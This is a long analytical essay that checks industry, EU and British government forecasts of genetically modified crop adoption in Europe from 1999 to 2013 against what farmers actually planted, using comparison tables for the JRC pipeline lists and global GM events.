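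The estimates that can be checked against real farms give mixed evidence on whether funding biased the forecasts. NCFAP's figures imply a gain of €156 per hectare from insect-resistant maize. In PG Economics' *EU losing out on contributions to sustainable farming from biotech traits* (2009), Brookes put the average gain of actual users in 2007 at €186, though he is not an independent judge. NCFAP's yield estimate looks too high. It used a gain of 15% over conventional maize treated with insecticide, while the Joint Research Centre's survey of Spanish farms found gains from zero to 12%.

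A yield estimate a few points too high cannot produce a forecast seven times too high. Funding may have had more effect on the choice of question. The seed companies wanted the moratorium to end, so even an accurate estimate of what it cost farmers was useful to them. Nobody was paying NCFAP to estimate how likely governments were to approve the crops.

### What the authors said they were estimating

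Gianessi described the purpose of his study to BioWorld. Europeans did not know what they were giving up because of the ban, he said, and "people should know what they are foregoing." He acknowledged that he had not dealt with the main worries of GM opponents, which were the spread of new genes to other plants, the protection of organic farming and the effects on harmless insects. If the purpose was to show what Europeans were giving up, the small area planted since 2003 does not count against the study, because it reflects how much farmers went without.

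Brookes and Barfoot cannot make quite the same defence, because their forecast gave specific years. They warned that the future of GM crops in the EU was subject to "considerable uncertainty", and their forecast began from the end of the moratorium. But they treated that end as something to plan for, as their title shows, and sold the forecast as a guide for business strategy.

Brookes came closest to revisiting his forecast in two later studies of insect-resistant maize. In the earlier one, on plantings from 1998 to 2006, he complained that the EU was "largely ignoring" a useful technology, according to PG Economics. In the 2009 release, he estimated that the crop would be profitable on 2.25 to 4 million hectares of the EU, depending on how bad the corn borers were that year. Farmers were then planting about 110,000 hectares and getting 8–12% of the possible income gain. He blamed the countries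 that had "effectively banned" the crop, naming Italy, France, Germany and Austria, and did not mention his forecast for 2013.

The 2003 forecast of 25–30% of the grain maize in the enlarged EU would have been about 2.5 to 2.9 million hectares, which is within his new range for the area where the crop would be profitable. The forecast thus came close to assuming that within ten years farmers would be using the crop nearly everywhere it was profitable.

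The maize areas for 2013 allow a rough test of his explanation. Austria, France, Germany, Greece and Italy, all of which had banned GM maize in law or in effect, grew 81% of the grain maize of the 15 older members. In the other ten countries, GM maize reached about 18% of the area, not very far below the forecast, though nearly all of it was in Spain. The explanation works less well for the enlarged EU. If Hungary and Poland, which also had bans, are left out too, the remaining countries grew 4.4 million hectares of grain maize, only 3.3% of it GM. More than half of that land was in Romania, where the government favoured GM maize but farmers had almost stopped planting it. In the Czech Republic, which had no ban either, the GM share of the maize area fell from 8% in 2008 to 2% in 2013, according to Inf'OGM.

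## The Joint Research Centre's 2003 list of crops to come, and how it was checked

A month after PG Economics announced its adoption shares, the European Commission's research service published a forecast by Karine Lheureux and six colleagues, *Review of GMOs under Research and Development and in the Pipeline in Europe* (2003). The team wanted to identify the GM plants most likely to reach the market in the next decade, as Scott reported in *Dramatic reduction in GM crop trials*. They drew up a list for each of three periods, without areas or percentages. In 2008 the Commission published a comparison of those lists with what had happened.

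### From the laboratory to the market

The Joint Research Centre's institute in Seville carried out the study at the request of the Commission's agriculture department, working with the University of Hohenheim and Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research. Between February and April 2002 the team surveyed companies, universities and public research centres by questionnaire and interview, according to the Commission press release reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* (2003).

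The team also analysed the EU's database of field trials. Anyone who wants to plant an unapproved GM crop outdoors, even on a small plot, must first notify a national authority, which sends a summary to the Commission. The database did not sort traits into categories, so the team went through all 1,687 notifications received up to February 2002 one by one (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004, *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*).

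The Joint Research Centre used each crop's stage of development in 2002 to set a rough date for its approval. A GM crop takes 8 to 12 years to develop. Scientists first work on the plant in the laboratory, then test it in the field for five or six years, and the field results form a core part of the safety dossier. Crops that were awaiting a decision in the EU, or that the EU, the United States, Canada or Argentina had already approved, went on the short-term list, for 2003 to 2007. Crops that developers had recently tested in European fields went on the medium-term list, for 2008 to 2012. Crops still in the laboratory went on the long-term list, for after 2012.

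The rule gives the earliest date a crop could arrive if its developer carries on and the authorities keep to their usual pace. Menrad and Menrad (2003), in *Future pipeline of GMOs in the European Union*, a conference paper from the same project, named the uncertain legal situation, unclear controls and doubtful demand as major constraints on selling GM products in the EU. But they still grouped the products by phase of development, so these constraints did not change the dates.

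The long-term list was also weak because many of the projects behind it belonged to organisations that seldom took their work to field trials. Public research institutions ran more than 60% of the laboratory projects, but together with universities they filed only 16% of the field trial notifications.

### The check of 2008

The European Commission's *GMO field trials in Europe and worldwide*, an appendix to a study of the EU's rules on field trials, contains the comparison. The reviewers had data up to the end of 2007, so they could directly test the short-term list, which contained 18 combinations of crop and trait. The table shows their findings alongside a stricter test, whether EU farmers planted the crop commercially in those years.

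| Predicted for 2003–2007 | Authorised for the EU market, according to the 2008 check | Planted by EU farmers, 2003–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Insect-resistant maize | yes | yes, since 1998 |
| Herbicide-tolerant maize | yes | no |
| Herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape | yes | no |
| Herbicide-tolerant soybeans | yes | no (Romania gave them up on joining) |
| Herbicide-tolerant sugar beet | yes | no |
| Herbicide-tolerant cotton | yes | no |
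| Insect-resistant cotton | yes | no |
| Maize with both traits | yes | no |
| Cotton with both traits | yes | no |
| Flowers with altered colour | yes (carnations) | not in the counts of GM area |
| Tomatoes with altered ripening | unclear | no |
| Potatoes with altered starch | pending | no |
| Insect-resistant potatoes | no | no |
| Herbicide-tolerant wheat | no | no |
| Herbicide-tolerant fodder beet | no | no |
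| Herbicide-tolerant chicory | no | no |
| Soybeans with altered starch or oil | no | no |
| Oilseed rape with altered starch or oil | no | no |

The reviewers credited the 2003 team with ten clear successes out of 18. The tomato is unclear because the reviewers' table shows one authorised line, but their text counts it as a failure. They used "marketing" to cover import, processing, food and feed as well as planting, which was fair because Lheureux and colleagues had not said which use they meant. If only planting counts, one prediction out of 18 came true, and Spanish farmers had already been growing that crop for five years when the list appeared.

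The other successes also included herbicide-tolerant soybeans, a herbicide-tolerant maize and coloured carnations, which the EU had approved before 1999. The rule put approved products on the short-term list, so these counted as correct forecasts if they were still approved.

The short-term list was a much better guide to what would be grown elsewhere. *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024* (2026) describes herbicide-tolerant maize, cotton, soybeans, oilseed rape and sugar beet as established crops. A grain importer could have used the list to predict what would soon arrive at European ports, but it was almost useless for predicting seed sales in France or Germany.

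The medium-term list had 20 combinations. In 2008 it was too early to look for them on the market, so the reviewers looked for variety registration trials, which come shortly before commercial sale. Only the potato with altered starch had reached this stage, with two notifications in 2004. This was the BASF potato later sold as Amflora, which was also on the short-term list and already late. Developers had run earlier-stage trials on six of the other combinations, such as fungus-resistant wheat and virus-resistant sugar beet. The remaining 13 had not appeared in any notification under the new directive.

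Amflora eventually made the medium-term list partly right, because farmers grew it in 2010 and 2011, on a few hundred hectares at most. European farmers have never grown any of the other 19 commercially.

For the long-term list, the reviewers checked only whether each crop had begun to appear in field trials. Five of the six groups of crops had. The reviewers were surprised that this list seemed more accurate than the medium-term one, but the easier test probably explains it. Poplars with altered lignin, for example, counted as a correct forecast on the basis of two notifications, both in France. Developers had filed 15 notifications for higher-yielding rice, but all were in Spain in 2003. The team had also forecast rice with added nutrients, apparently because a Japanese institute had forecast it for Japan, but nobody tested any in Europe.

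The reviewers concluded that some GM crops in the EU were "five or more years behind" the 2003 predictions and that many others had come to a standstill. The difference matters to anyone using the forecast, because a delayed crop still reaches the market. Their example of a delay was the starch potato, which they expected to go on sale in 2008 but which did not do so until 2010.

### The fall in field trials

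Notifications of field trials in the EU peaked at 264 in 1997, fell to 56 in 2002 and rose to 111 in 2007. Part of the increase after 2002 came from enlargement. Countries that joined in 2004 and 2007 received 31 of the notifications in 2007, while the 15 older members received about 80, less than a third of the 1997 figure. In the United States the yearly number peaked at 1,141 in 2002 and was still 867 in 2007, though the EU and US figures are not counted in the same way.

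The kinds of trials also changed, as the next table shows. It combines counts by Lheureux and Menrad with counts by the 2008 reviewers.

| Field trial notifications | 1991 to February 2002 | Under the new directive, to end of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,687 | 431 |
| France | over 500 | 73 |
| Italy | 272 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 209 | 6 |
| Spain | 180 | 162 |
| Maize, share of total | 26% | 58% |
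| Oilseed rape, share of total | 21% | 3% |
| Sugar beet, share of total | 16% | 1% |
| Potatoes, share of total | 11% | 15% |

Spain's figure is somewhat inflated because Spain requires a new notification every year, while other countries let one notification cover several years. Even so, trials had moved to the country where farmers were already planting a GM crop. In December 2003, NCFAP expected every European grower to adopt GM sugar beet, but the crop's share works out at about five notifications in five years. The number of plant species also fell, from 68 under the old directive to 31 under the new one. Large companies' share of the notifications rose from about 35% in 2003 to almost 80% in 2007, while research institutes' share fell to 15%.

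The 2003 team had expected more crops with output traits, which change the harvested product, such as its oil or starch. Input traits change the work of growing the crop. The two kinds were about equally common in European laboratories, according to GMWatch's *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (2003), a repost of a news article by Peter Mitchell in Nature Biotechnology. But output traits made up only 18% of the traits in field trials up to 2001, and 12% from 2001 to 2007.

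### Why cancel, and why expect a surge

Of the developers who answered the survey, 39% had cancelled GM research projects in the previous four years, and in the private sector 61% had. The most common main reason was the unclear legal situation, which about 22% named, according to *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*, from CORDIS, the Commission's research news service. Low public acceptance and an uncertain market came next. According to Mitchell, about a quarter of public institutes and universities had cancelled projects. They blamed a lack of money or doubts about whether the science would work more often than companies did.

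Yet the announcements of the study were hopeful. The Commission's press release said that applications for authorisation were "now expected to accelerate", and Philippe Busquin, the research commissioner, also expected more. Fraunhofer's release, in CORDIS's *Strong decrease in field trials with genetically modified plants in the EU*, described the pipeline as "chock-full" and said the EU expected another surge in field tests.

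All of them pointed to Directive 2001/18, which had applied since October 2002. A clear law should bring the developers back if the unclear law was their main reason for cancelling, but the directive could deal with only one of the three main complaints. Shoppers and supermarkets had not changed their minds, so a company that doubted it could sell the harvest had no more reason to run a trial than before. The legal complaint also remained. Times Higher Education's *Genetically Modified Organisms (GMOs)* (2003) reports that 19 applications were pending that March, ten of them for planting, and that the Commission expected no decision before the autumn. The first approval, in May 2004, was for import.

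The full pipeline was also weak evidence, because it counted projects that scientists had begun, many of them before the moratorium, and ignored how fast developers were abandoning them. By the team's own rule, a crop needs five or six years in the field before approval, so a 76% fall in new trials between 1998 and 2001 meant that few new crops would be ready for approval in the middle of the decade. The lists did not reflect this because the team classed a crop as recently tested even if its developer had since stopped work on it.

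The researchers were more pessimistic than the publicity. Klaus Menrad said that a longer moratorium would make companies more likely to move their research abroad, according to Times Higher Education's *Putting GM trials back on the table* (2003). In their 2004 article, he and Lheureux wrote that if the slowdown continued, new GM varieties "might not be expected in the short term" and many applications would be for import and processing only. That was close to what happened, but it fits badly with a short-term list of 18 combinations. The press release had included the same warning about imports, a few paragraphs before its forecast of more applications.

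Some of the surge did come. Field trials did double by 2007, and companies submitted more applications for authorisation than the EU could keep up with. The forecast failed at the next step, from application to planting, which the team had assumed would only take time.

### The outlook to 2018

The 2008 review added its own tentative forecast of the GM crops that would enter European field trials up to 2018. It used trials in the United States and Canada and the published plans of five companies: Monsanto, Pioneer, Syngenta, Bayer and BASF. For 2008 to 2012 it listed improved versions of the existing herbicide-tolerant and insect-resistant crops, drought-resistant maize, insect-resistant soybeans and soybeans with altered oil. For 2013 to 2017 it listed higher-yielding maize, soybeans and rape, insect-resistant rice, and fungus resistance in potatoes, wheat, barley and rape.

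The reviewers carried over some entries from the list they had just checked. Lheureux and colleagues had expected fungus-resistant wheat and virus-resistant sugar beet between 2008 and 2012, and the reviewers moved both to 2013 to 2017. They wrote that North American activity could serve as a "barometer" for Europe, although their figures showed trials falling by three quarters in Europe while the number of American trials held up.

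The barometer worked for North America, where drought-tolerant maize, which the reviewers thought very close to sale, was in commercial cultivation by 2014. In Europe, farmers planted none of the crops in the outlook. In 2018 MON810 was still the only GM crop grown commercially in the EU, and most of the companies whose plans the reviewers had read had stopped trying to get crops approved for planting there. The outlook may have done better on its own terms, as a forecast of field trials, because crops reach trials more easily than commercial planting.

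### The worldwide forecast of 2009

The next forecast from Seville, the Joint Research Centre's *The global pipeline of new GM crops* (2009), looked at GM crops worldwide instead of planting in Europe. Importers had begun to lose cargoes over traces of GM crops that the EU had not approved, and Alexander Stein and Emilio Rodríguez-Cerezo, who had also worked on the 2003 study, wanted to know how much worse this could get. Regulators approve GM crops by event, meaning a single successful insertion of new DNA, together with all the plants bred from it. About 30 events were in cultivation worldwide, and the paper predicted over 120 by 2015.

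The forecasters had sorted GM events into five groups by how close they were to market and discussed them at a workshop with companies, regulators and the food and feed trade. This was the 2003 method applied to the whole world, with more expert advice. *Growing GM crops worldwide could disrupt international trade* (AgroPages, 2009) gives the forecast for each crop. *The global pipeline of GM crops out to 2020* (Parisi, Tillie and Rodríguez-Cerezo, 2016) repeats the count for 2014 and so gives the outcome.

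| Crop | Events grown in 2008 | Forecast for 2015 | Events grown in 2014 | Authorised somewhere but not on sale, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | 1 | 17 | 5 | 10 |
| Maize | 9 | 24 | 15 | 8 |
| Oilseed rape | 4 | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Cotton | 12 | 27 | 16 | 6 |
| Rice | 0 | 15 | 1 | 4 |
| Potatoes | 0 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Other crops | 7 | 23 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 33 | 122 | 49 | 53 |

The number of events rose by 16, against a forecast rise of 89. Measuring a year early can explain only a little of the gap. Including the 53 events that some government had authorised but nobody was selling raises the total to 102 and makes the forecast look far better, but the forecast started from 33 events in cultivation, and the comparable starting figure for authorised events was 42. *2020 Outlook*, a slide presentation (Parisi, 2015), restates the 2008 projection as 103 events on the market in 2014, which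 makes the match look almost exact.

Parisi and colleagues traced what happened to each group. In 2008 the pipeline held 97 events that had not yet reached farmers: 9 authorised but not on sale, 23 with regulators and 65 in late development. By 2014 farmers were growing 12 of them, but would have had to be growing 89 for the forecast of 122 to be right. The earlier study had also missed seven of the 19 new events that farmers were growing, more than a third, because it had not listed them at any stage. Five of those seven came from the main GM companies.

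European governments cannot explain much of the shortfall, because an event counted if farmers grew it in any country. Parisi and colleagues suggest that some products failed because of poor market conditions or disappointing large-scale trials, and others because of public hostility or the cost of regulation. Pipeline lists evidently overstate arrivals by a wide margin even where governments are willing to approve GM crops. The 2003 list would have overstated them anyway, and European politics increased the error. In 2014 EU farmers grew one of the world's 49 events, MON810, on 143,016 hectares, 92% of them in Spain, according to the industry-backed ISAAA's *Global status of GM crops 2014 executive summary* (2015).

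Stein and Rodríguez-Cerezo knew that some GM crops in development never reach the market. In *International Trade and the Global Pipeline of New GM Crops* (2010), they discussed a 2004 survey by Graff and colleagues that had found 49 GM crops with improved quality due for sale by 2015. Graff and colleagues had warned that only a fraction would reach the market, a warning that Stein and Rodríguez-Cerezo called "clear-sighted".

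The Joint Research Centre's worry about trade proved better founded than its count of coming crops. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization surveyed governments in 2013 and found 60 incidents of GM traces in shipments between 2001 and 2009, then 138 between 2009 and 2013. Many cases began with traces from field trials, so GM crops can cause trade problems even when no farmer is growing them commercially.

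For 2020, Parisi and colleagues projected 96 events in cultivation and 123 more authorised but not on sale. They assumed that events would keep moving between stages at the rate observed from 2008 to 2014, so the projection allowed for dropouts, which the 2009 forecast had largely left out. It still implied that the number in cultivation would nearly double in six years, after growing by half in the previous six, because so many authorised events were not yet on sale.

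## The British government's five scenarios of 2003

The Joint Research Centre sorted crops by their stage of development and left public hostility and unclear law out of its forecast dates. In July 2003 the British Cabinet Office's Strategy Unit built a study around those two problems. *Field Work: Weighing up the Costs and Benefits of GM Crops* described five possible futures for GM crops in Britain but gave no adoption shares or probabilities. The Strategy Unit also judged that weak demand would hold GM crops back in the short term, and British farmers have not planted any commercially since.

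### The commission

In 2001 the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, an official advisory body, called for a public debate before any GM crop went into commercial use. The government agreed to a debate, a review of the science and an economic study. Margaret Beckett (2003), the environment secretary, asked the Strategy Unit, which worked for the Prime Minister on long-term policy, to do the economic study. Its team was to weigh the costs and benefits of growing or not growing GM crops over the next 10 to 15 years, but not to make recommendations.

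The team published its plan in September 2002, and GMWatch's *Urgent* (2002) reproduces it in full. The scenarios would differ in how much land GM crops covered, which crops farmers grew and how much GM food people ate. One scenario would have no GM crops.

Greenpeace (2002) called the plan "worse than useless". It wrongly complained that every scenario ended in commercial planting, although the plan promised a "no GM" scenario. Two of its other objections have held up better. Greenpeace warned that people often mistake scenarios for predictions, and it doubted what it took to be the plan's assumption that the rest of Europe would go ahead with GM crops whatever Britain did.

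### Two axes and five futures

In an October 2003 talk, also titled *Field Work*, the team leader Ian Coates (2003) placed the scenarios on two axes. One axis was whether the British public accepts or rejects GM, and the other was whether GM crops have their own rules or fall under the same rules as other crops. The axes give four scenarios, and the fifth is a decision not to grow GM crops. The table matches Coates's names for the scenarios with the descriptions in Brown's Guardian article *GM foods* (2003).

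| Scenario | British public | Regulation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the fabric | accepts GM | increasingly the same as for other food | large areas of GM crops |
| Separate weave | accepts GM more and more over time | strict approval, labelling and monitoring after sale | GM crops gain acceptance under close supervision |
| Bare minimum | rejects GM | strict | very little planting, at least in the short term |
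| Tangled threads | rejects GM | lax, with no proper separation of GM crops | damage to conventional and organic farms, and activists destroy GM fields |
| Not made in the UK | prefers conventional or organic food | an explicit decision against commercial planting | niche markets for British non-GM produce |

The team also considered "shocks and surprises" that could upset any of these scenarios, and held a seminar on them in April 2003, according to BakeryandSnacks' *UK government still uncertain on GM Crops*. Coates listed four kinds: health, the environment, innovation, and politics or economics. Under Bare minimum, for example, the public might slowly come to accept GM crops, but only if there was no health scare or other disaster. According to Brown, the team also warned that refusing GM crops altogether could lead to a trade war with the United States and the loss of what remained of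 British research on GM crops.

### The judgement on demand

The team concluded that the existing GM crops could save British farmers some money and trouble, but that few of them suited British conditions. In its report, as quoted by Just Food, the team expected consumers' hostility to limit sales at first, which would reduce the value of the existing crops. Coates also cited the policies of retailers, who were keeping GM ingredients out of their products. Brown reported that farmers would have had to export any GM harvest they couldn't sell in the very limited market for animal feed.

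In February, the consultants Brookes and Barfoot of PG Economics had been much more hopeful. They forecast that by 2013 herbicide-tolerant varieties would cover between a fifth and a half of the EU's oilseed rape, maize and sugar beet, the same crops that British scientists were testing in the field.

The Strategy Unit reached a different answer from Brookes and Barfoot because it gave much more weight to whether anyone would buy the harvest. Brookes and Barfoot had expected consumers' reluctance to fade within ten years. The farm economics were similar, since PG Economics had written the Strategy Unit's background study on farm profits and the team accepted that the crops could cut costs.

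The team put no number on "limited", which could mean no GM crops or a few per cent of the land. Pete Riley, a campaigner at Friends of the Earth, was more precise. He told the Guardian that he could not see any farm owner in Britain wanting to grow GM crops in the next five years. Nobody grew them, but farmers had no approved seed to buy, so the outcome does not show whether they wanted to.

### "GM Nation?"

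The public debate, called "GM Nation?", took place in the summer of 2003. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* describes six large regional meetings, followed by between 400 and 700 smaller ones. People sent in about 37,000 feedback forms. The final report found that people were generally uneasy about GM and that few supported early commercial planting.

The people at the open meetings had chosen to come, and many already had strong views. The organisers therefore also ran ten discussion groups of people with little knowledge of GM or involvement in it. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. Members were less certain than the people at the open meetings, and wanted to delay GM crops rather than abandon them. Just over half of the open participants wanted no GM crops in Britain under any circumstances. By their second meeting, the groups saw more benefit in GM medicines but worried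 more about the risks.

Michael McCarthy reported in the New Zealand Herald that the Agricultural Biotechnology Council, an industry group, disputed the result and claimed that campaigners had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms, and that the debate's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected the claim. Horlick-Jones and colleagues, who evaluated the debate independently, concluded in 2004 that outright opposition was probably lower than the debate suggested.

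A poll taken just after the debate supports that conclusion. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that of 1,363 people interviewed, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. John Whittingdale, a Conservative, told Parliament the following March that 90% of the public opposed commercial planting, but his figure came from the debate, not a representative sample. The poll still found nearly three opponents for every supporter, which fits the Strategy Unit's view of demand.

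### The farm-scale trials

The British government was also waiting for the results of large field trials. In 1998 English Nature, its wildlife adviser, had warned that herbicide-tolerant crops might harm farmland wildlife. Weeds feed insects, and insects feed birds, so a more effective weedkiller could leave both with less to eat. The industry agreed not to plant GM crops commercially until the trials were finished.

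The researchers split each field in two. The farmer grew a GM crop on one half, using the weedkiller its maker recommended, and a conventional crop on the other, using the usual weedkillers. The researchers then compared the plants and animals on the two halves. They calculated that they would need 60 to 75 sites for each crop because fields vary so much. *Dedicated biomass crops can enhance biodiversity in the arable landscape*, a later study that reused the data, counts 255 fields of beet, maize, and spring-sown and winter-sown oilseed rape.

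The results for the three spring-sown crops came out in October 2003, three months after the Strategy Unit's report. Squire, a member of the research team, explains them in *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops*. Farmers usually spray conventional crops around sowing time, which kills the early weeds but lets later ones grow and set seed. They sprayed GM beet and rape later, which killed those weeds too and left fewer seeds for the following years. GM maize, however, had more surviving weeds than conventional maize, because the conventional weedkillers, mainly atrazine and its relatives, were so effective.

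That comparison had a weakness, since the EU was phasing out atrazine. In March 2004 a parliamentary committee called the maize trials invalid and said the government should allow no commercial planting until it had retested the crop, according to BioCentury's *U.K. releases anti-GMO report* (2004). The government relied on a reassessment by other scientists in Nature, which found that the result still held. The trials could not show how farmers would use the crops over many years. Wildlife in the trials also differed more between crop species than between GM and conventional versions of the same crop.

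### A conditional yes, and a withdrawal

On 9 March 2004 Beckett (2004) told Parliament that Britain would oppose growing the GM beet and rape anywhere in the EU under the herbicide regime used in the trials. She agreed in principle to growing the herbicide-tolerant maize, a fodder variety called Chardon LL made by the German company Bayer CropScience. Chardon LL carries T25, one of the GM maize lines the EU had cleared in the 1990s.

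The conditions were demanding. Farmers would have to grow the maize as in the trials, or in some other way that did no environmental harm, and the EU would have to add this requirement to its consent, which expired in October 2006. Bayer would have to study how weedkiller use on conventional maize was changing and submit new evidence if it wanted the consent renewed. The variety still needed a place on the national seed list and a separate pesticide approval. The government also planned a binding code for keeping GM and other harvests apart, and said that the GM sector would have to fund any compensation for neighbours. Beckett expected no planting before spring 2005, which would leave at most two growing seasons before the consent expired.

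The seed list was itself an obstacle, because the governments of Scotland and Wales also had to agree. Friends of the Earth said both were thought reluctant, according to FoodNavigator's *UK agrees to GM crop, in principle* (2004).

Bayer gave up on Chardon LL three weeks later. Bayer CropScience (2004) blamed conditions whose details were still missing, which meant another "open-ended" delay and made a five-year-old variety "economically non-viable". According to eFeedLink (2004), a company spokesman added that nobody had settled the planting distances or who would pay for damage, and that British demand for feed maize was very limited. He did not mention supermarkets or shoppers. Chardon LL was grown for animal feed, and because meat was exempt from labelling, it was less exposed to consumer refusal than a food crop.

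CORDIS's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* notes that Bayer was the only company with authorisation for GM maize in Britain, and that the government now expected no GM crops for the "foreseeable future". In the Financial Times article *Beckett is blamed as Bayer bins GM plan*, Mason (2004) thought planting unlikely before 2008, when GM oilseed rape might win approval, though it never did.

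### Britain in 2026

British farmers still grow no GM crops commercially. *Genetic Modification Inspectorate* lists inspections of research trials up to March 2026 but no commercial cultivation.

England has taken gene-edited plants out of its GM law if their changes could have arisen through conventional breeding. The new regime took effect on 13 November 2025, according to Farmers Weekly's *Gene editing clears final hurdle in Parliament*. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland kept the older rules. Genetic Literacy Project's *United Kingdom* reports that no gene-edited crop had completed the process by spring 2026. Seed sales were still on hold that May until there was a list of approved varieties, according to a minister's answer to Parliament, *Genetically Modified Organisms* (Eagle, 2026). In September, the *Precision breeding release notice reference PBR26010*, for a trial of gene-edited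 rapeseed, still required the developer to keep the plants off the market until it had official confirmation.

The Strategy Unit's list of shocks included innovation, which could cover a technique like gene editing. Gene editing came too late to affect planting within the study's horizon of 10 to 15 years, which ended between 2013 and 2018.

### Which scenario came closest

The "Bare minimum" scenario came closest. More of the public opposed GM food than supported it, regulation was strict and specific to GM, and planting was zero, below even the "very little" in the scenario. Zero planting fits "Not made in the UK" better, but that scenario required an explicit decision against GM crops, and Beckett had told Parliament that there was no scientific case for a blanket ban. "Not made in the UK" fit Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland better from 2015, when the United Kingdom used the EU opt-out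 to exclude MON810 from them, but England never opted out.

Chardon LL was stopped by a company's decision that an approval was not worth having, and none of the five scenarios depended on a decision like that. The team did see the connection between regulation and profit. GeneWatch UK, a campaign group whose response GMWatch reposted, noted that the study showed weaker rules bringing higher profits. But the two axes were the British public and the rules for GM crops, so a company's choices appeared only as a consequence of them. The axes also did not treat votes in Brussels separately. After 2004 Britain could not have grown a new GM crop without a cultivation authorisation that the EU hardly ever gave, as Greenpeace's doubt about the rest of Europe had suggested.

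### What the scenarios can take credit for

The Strategy Unit deserves credit for including scenarios with little or no planting. In all three of Brookes and Barfoot's scenarios, the EU went on to approve GM crops for planting. A British seed merchant who read only their work would have had no reason to plan for a market with little or no demand for GM seed.

Including the right future was easy because the scenarios covered almost every outcome. The public either accepts GM crops or rejects them, and the rules are either specific to GM or not, so nearly any outcome falls somewhere on the chart. If planting had reached half of all British sugar beet by 2013, the team could have pointed to "Part of the fabric". If the team had given "Bare minimum" and "Not made in the UK" a combined chance of 70%, for example, we could now measure how much better it had done than the consultants. The judgement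 on demand deserves more credit than the scenarios, because widespread planting in the first few years would have proved it wrong.

Supporters of the method would answer that scenarios are not meant to be forecasts. The Systems Thinker, a management publication, describes them as backdrops for assessing different strategies. Cranfield University's *Food and Feed System Scenarios* (2014), written for the Food Standards Agency, suggests that the real future may lie somewhere within their range. On publication day, Elliot Morley, a minister in Beckett's department, defended the five scenarios as a range of potential futures that illustrated the trade-offs, according to 4NI's *Report finds GM crops will offer 'limited' economic benefit* (2003).

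On that view, the scenarios should be judged by whether they improved decisions. Bare minimum and Tangled threads differ in whether the government regulates GM crops properly before farmers plant them. The scenarios support doing so, and in 2004 Beckett expected separation rules to be in place before any commercial planting. However, she credited the advisory commission with the idea for the code, and cited the Strategy Unit only for its finding that current crops offered small benefits and future ones might offer more. There is therefore little evidence that the scenarios themselves changed a decision.

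People also read the scenarios as predictions, as Greenpeace had warned. Brown told Guardian readers that two of the five were "non-starters" and that Tangled threads was the most likely outcome if the government gave an early go-ahead. Readers want to know which future is likely, so journalists will offer their own judgments if the experts don't.

### The team leader's account of the mistakes

Coates gave his talk to the Foundation for Science and Technology, a London discussion forum, three months after publication. He called the project "a roller-coaster ride" and showed some of the reactions to it, including Greenpeace's "worse than useless". He said the first plan had reflected too few points of view, and the team had consulted people indirectly at first when it should have involved them. He added that the team had reached some important groups only late in the project and had failed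 to see at the start that its own work would affect how much people trusted the government's motives.

All of these mistakes concern how the team worked with other people. In October 2003 Coates could not yet know how the scenarios would turn out, and he defended the team's openness, including its practice of publishing drafts as it worked. But one of his lessons also applies to the scenarios, that categories are helpful but "they are often not how people think". The first axis of his chart had two positions, accepting GM or rejecting it, but the largest group in that summer's poll had neither accepted nor rejected it.

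## What banks and seed companies expected, 1999 to 2013

Unlike the Strategy Unit's officials, who had no financial stake in their five scenarios, seed companies and stock analysts were risking their own or their clients' money. Some of them had reached a view on Europe several years earlier. Their forecasts were among the most confident and most pessimistic of the period.

### What Monsanto expected

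Monsanto, based in St. Louis, led the GM crop industry. Its main farm product was Roundup, a glyphosate weedkiller whose patents were running out, and crops that survived Roundup gave farmers a reason to keep buying it. Chataway and Tait (2000) interviewed Monsanto managers in Europe and the United States for *PITA*, an EU-funded case study, which put the company's spending on acquisitions since 1996 at more than $8 billion.

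In its annual report for 1998, Monsanto forecast that GM crops would cover 74 million hectares (183 million acres) worldwide by 2002, up from 23 million hectares in 1998. It expected a growing share of this area to be outside North America, with Latin America and Asia contributing most to the growth. It also planned to launch a Roundup-tolerant sugar beet in 1999.

The company's spending is better evidence of its hopes for Europe. In 1998 it paid about half a billion dollars for Plant Breeding International, a wheat breeder in Cambridge, and managers said the purchase made Europe essential to the business. They hoped mainly for a hybrid wheat. One of them described the calculation: "multiply the number of acres under wheat today by some technology fee".

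Monsanto's planners had a probabilistic model that could account for public hostility when estimating how quickly farmers would adopt a crop. But executives often overrode the results, especially when they wanted to buy a company. One manager described colleagues who drew a straight line and ignored the rest of the analysis. Another said the company had "an almost unshakeable faith in our biotechnology".

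Managers knew that approval was difficult in Europe, where more than 60 agencies had reviewed one soybean. One manager wanted a single EU agency to approve crops for every member state. The EU soon created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), but national governments kept their votes on approvals.

Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, expected scientific proof to win over sceptical Europeans eventually, according to Vidal (1999). On 3 May 1999 he told analysts in New York that earnings per share would grow by 25–30% a year until 2002 (SeedQuest, *Monsanto Chairman confirms 1999-2002 performance targets*, 1999).

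### "GMOs Are Dead"

On 21 May 1999, less than three weeks after Shapiro's meeting, Deutsche Bank sent investors a note titled "GMOs Are Dead". Few people outside financial markets noticed until August, when the Guardian ran a front-page story by Brown and Vidal (1999), *GM (Genetically Modified food) investors told to sell their shares*.

Reports differ on who wrote Deutsche Bank's notes. Brown and Vidal named only Frank Mitsch and Jennifer Mitchell, analysts in Washington. *European bank warns against investing in GMOs*, from the environmental news service edie, credited Timothy Ramey with "GMOs Are Dead" and an earlier note, "The trouble with GMOs". The Daily Mail also named Ramey. Multinational Monitor's *Biotech Futures* (2000) called Mitsch the principal author of a note on the chemical company DuPont. The likeliest explanation is that Ramey wrote the two notes edie described, and Mitsch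 and Mitchell wrote the one on DuPont. The Science Museum Group's archive holds the DuPont note, *Du Pont* (1999), and dates it 12 July. Its subtitle is "AgBiotech: Thanks, but no thanks?", which the Guardian printed without the question mark.

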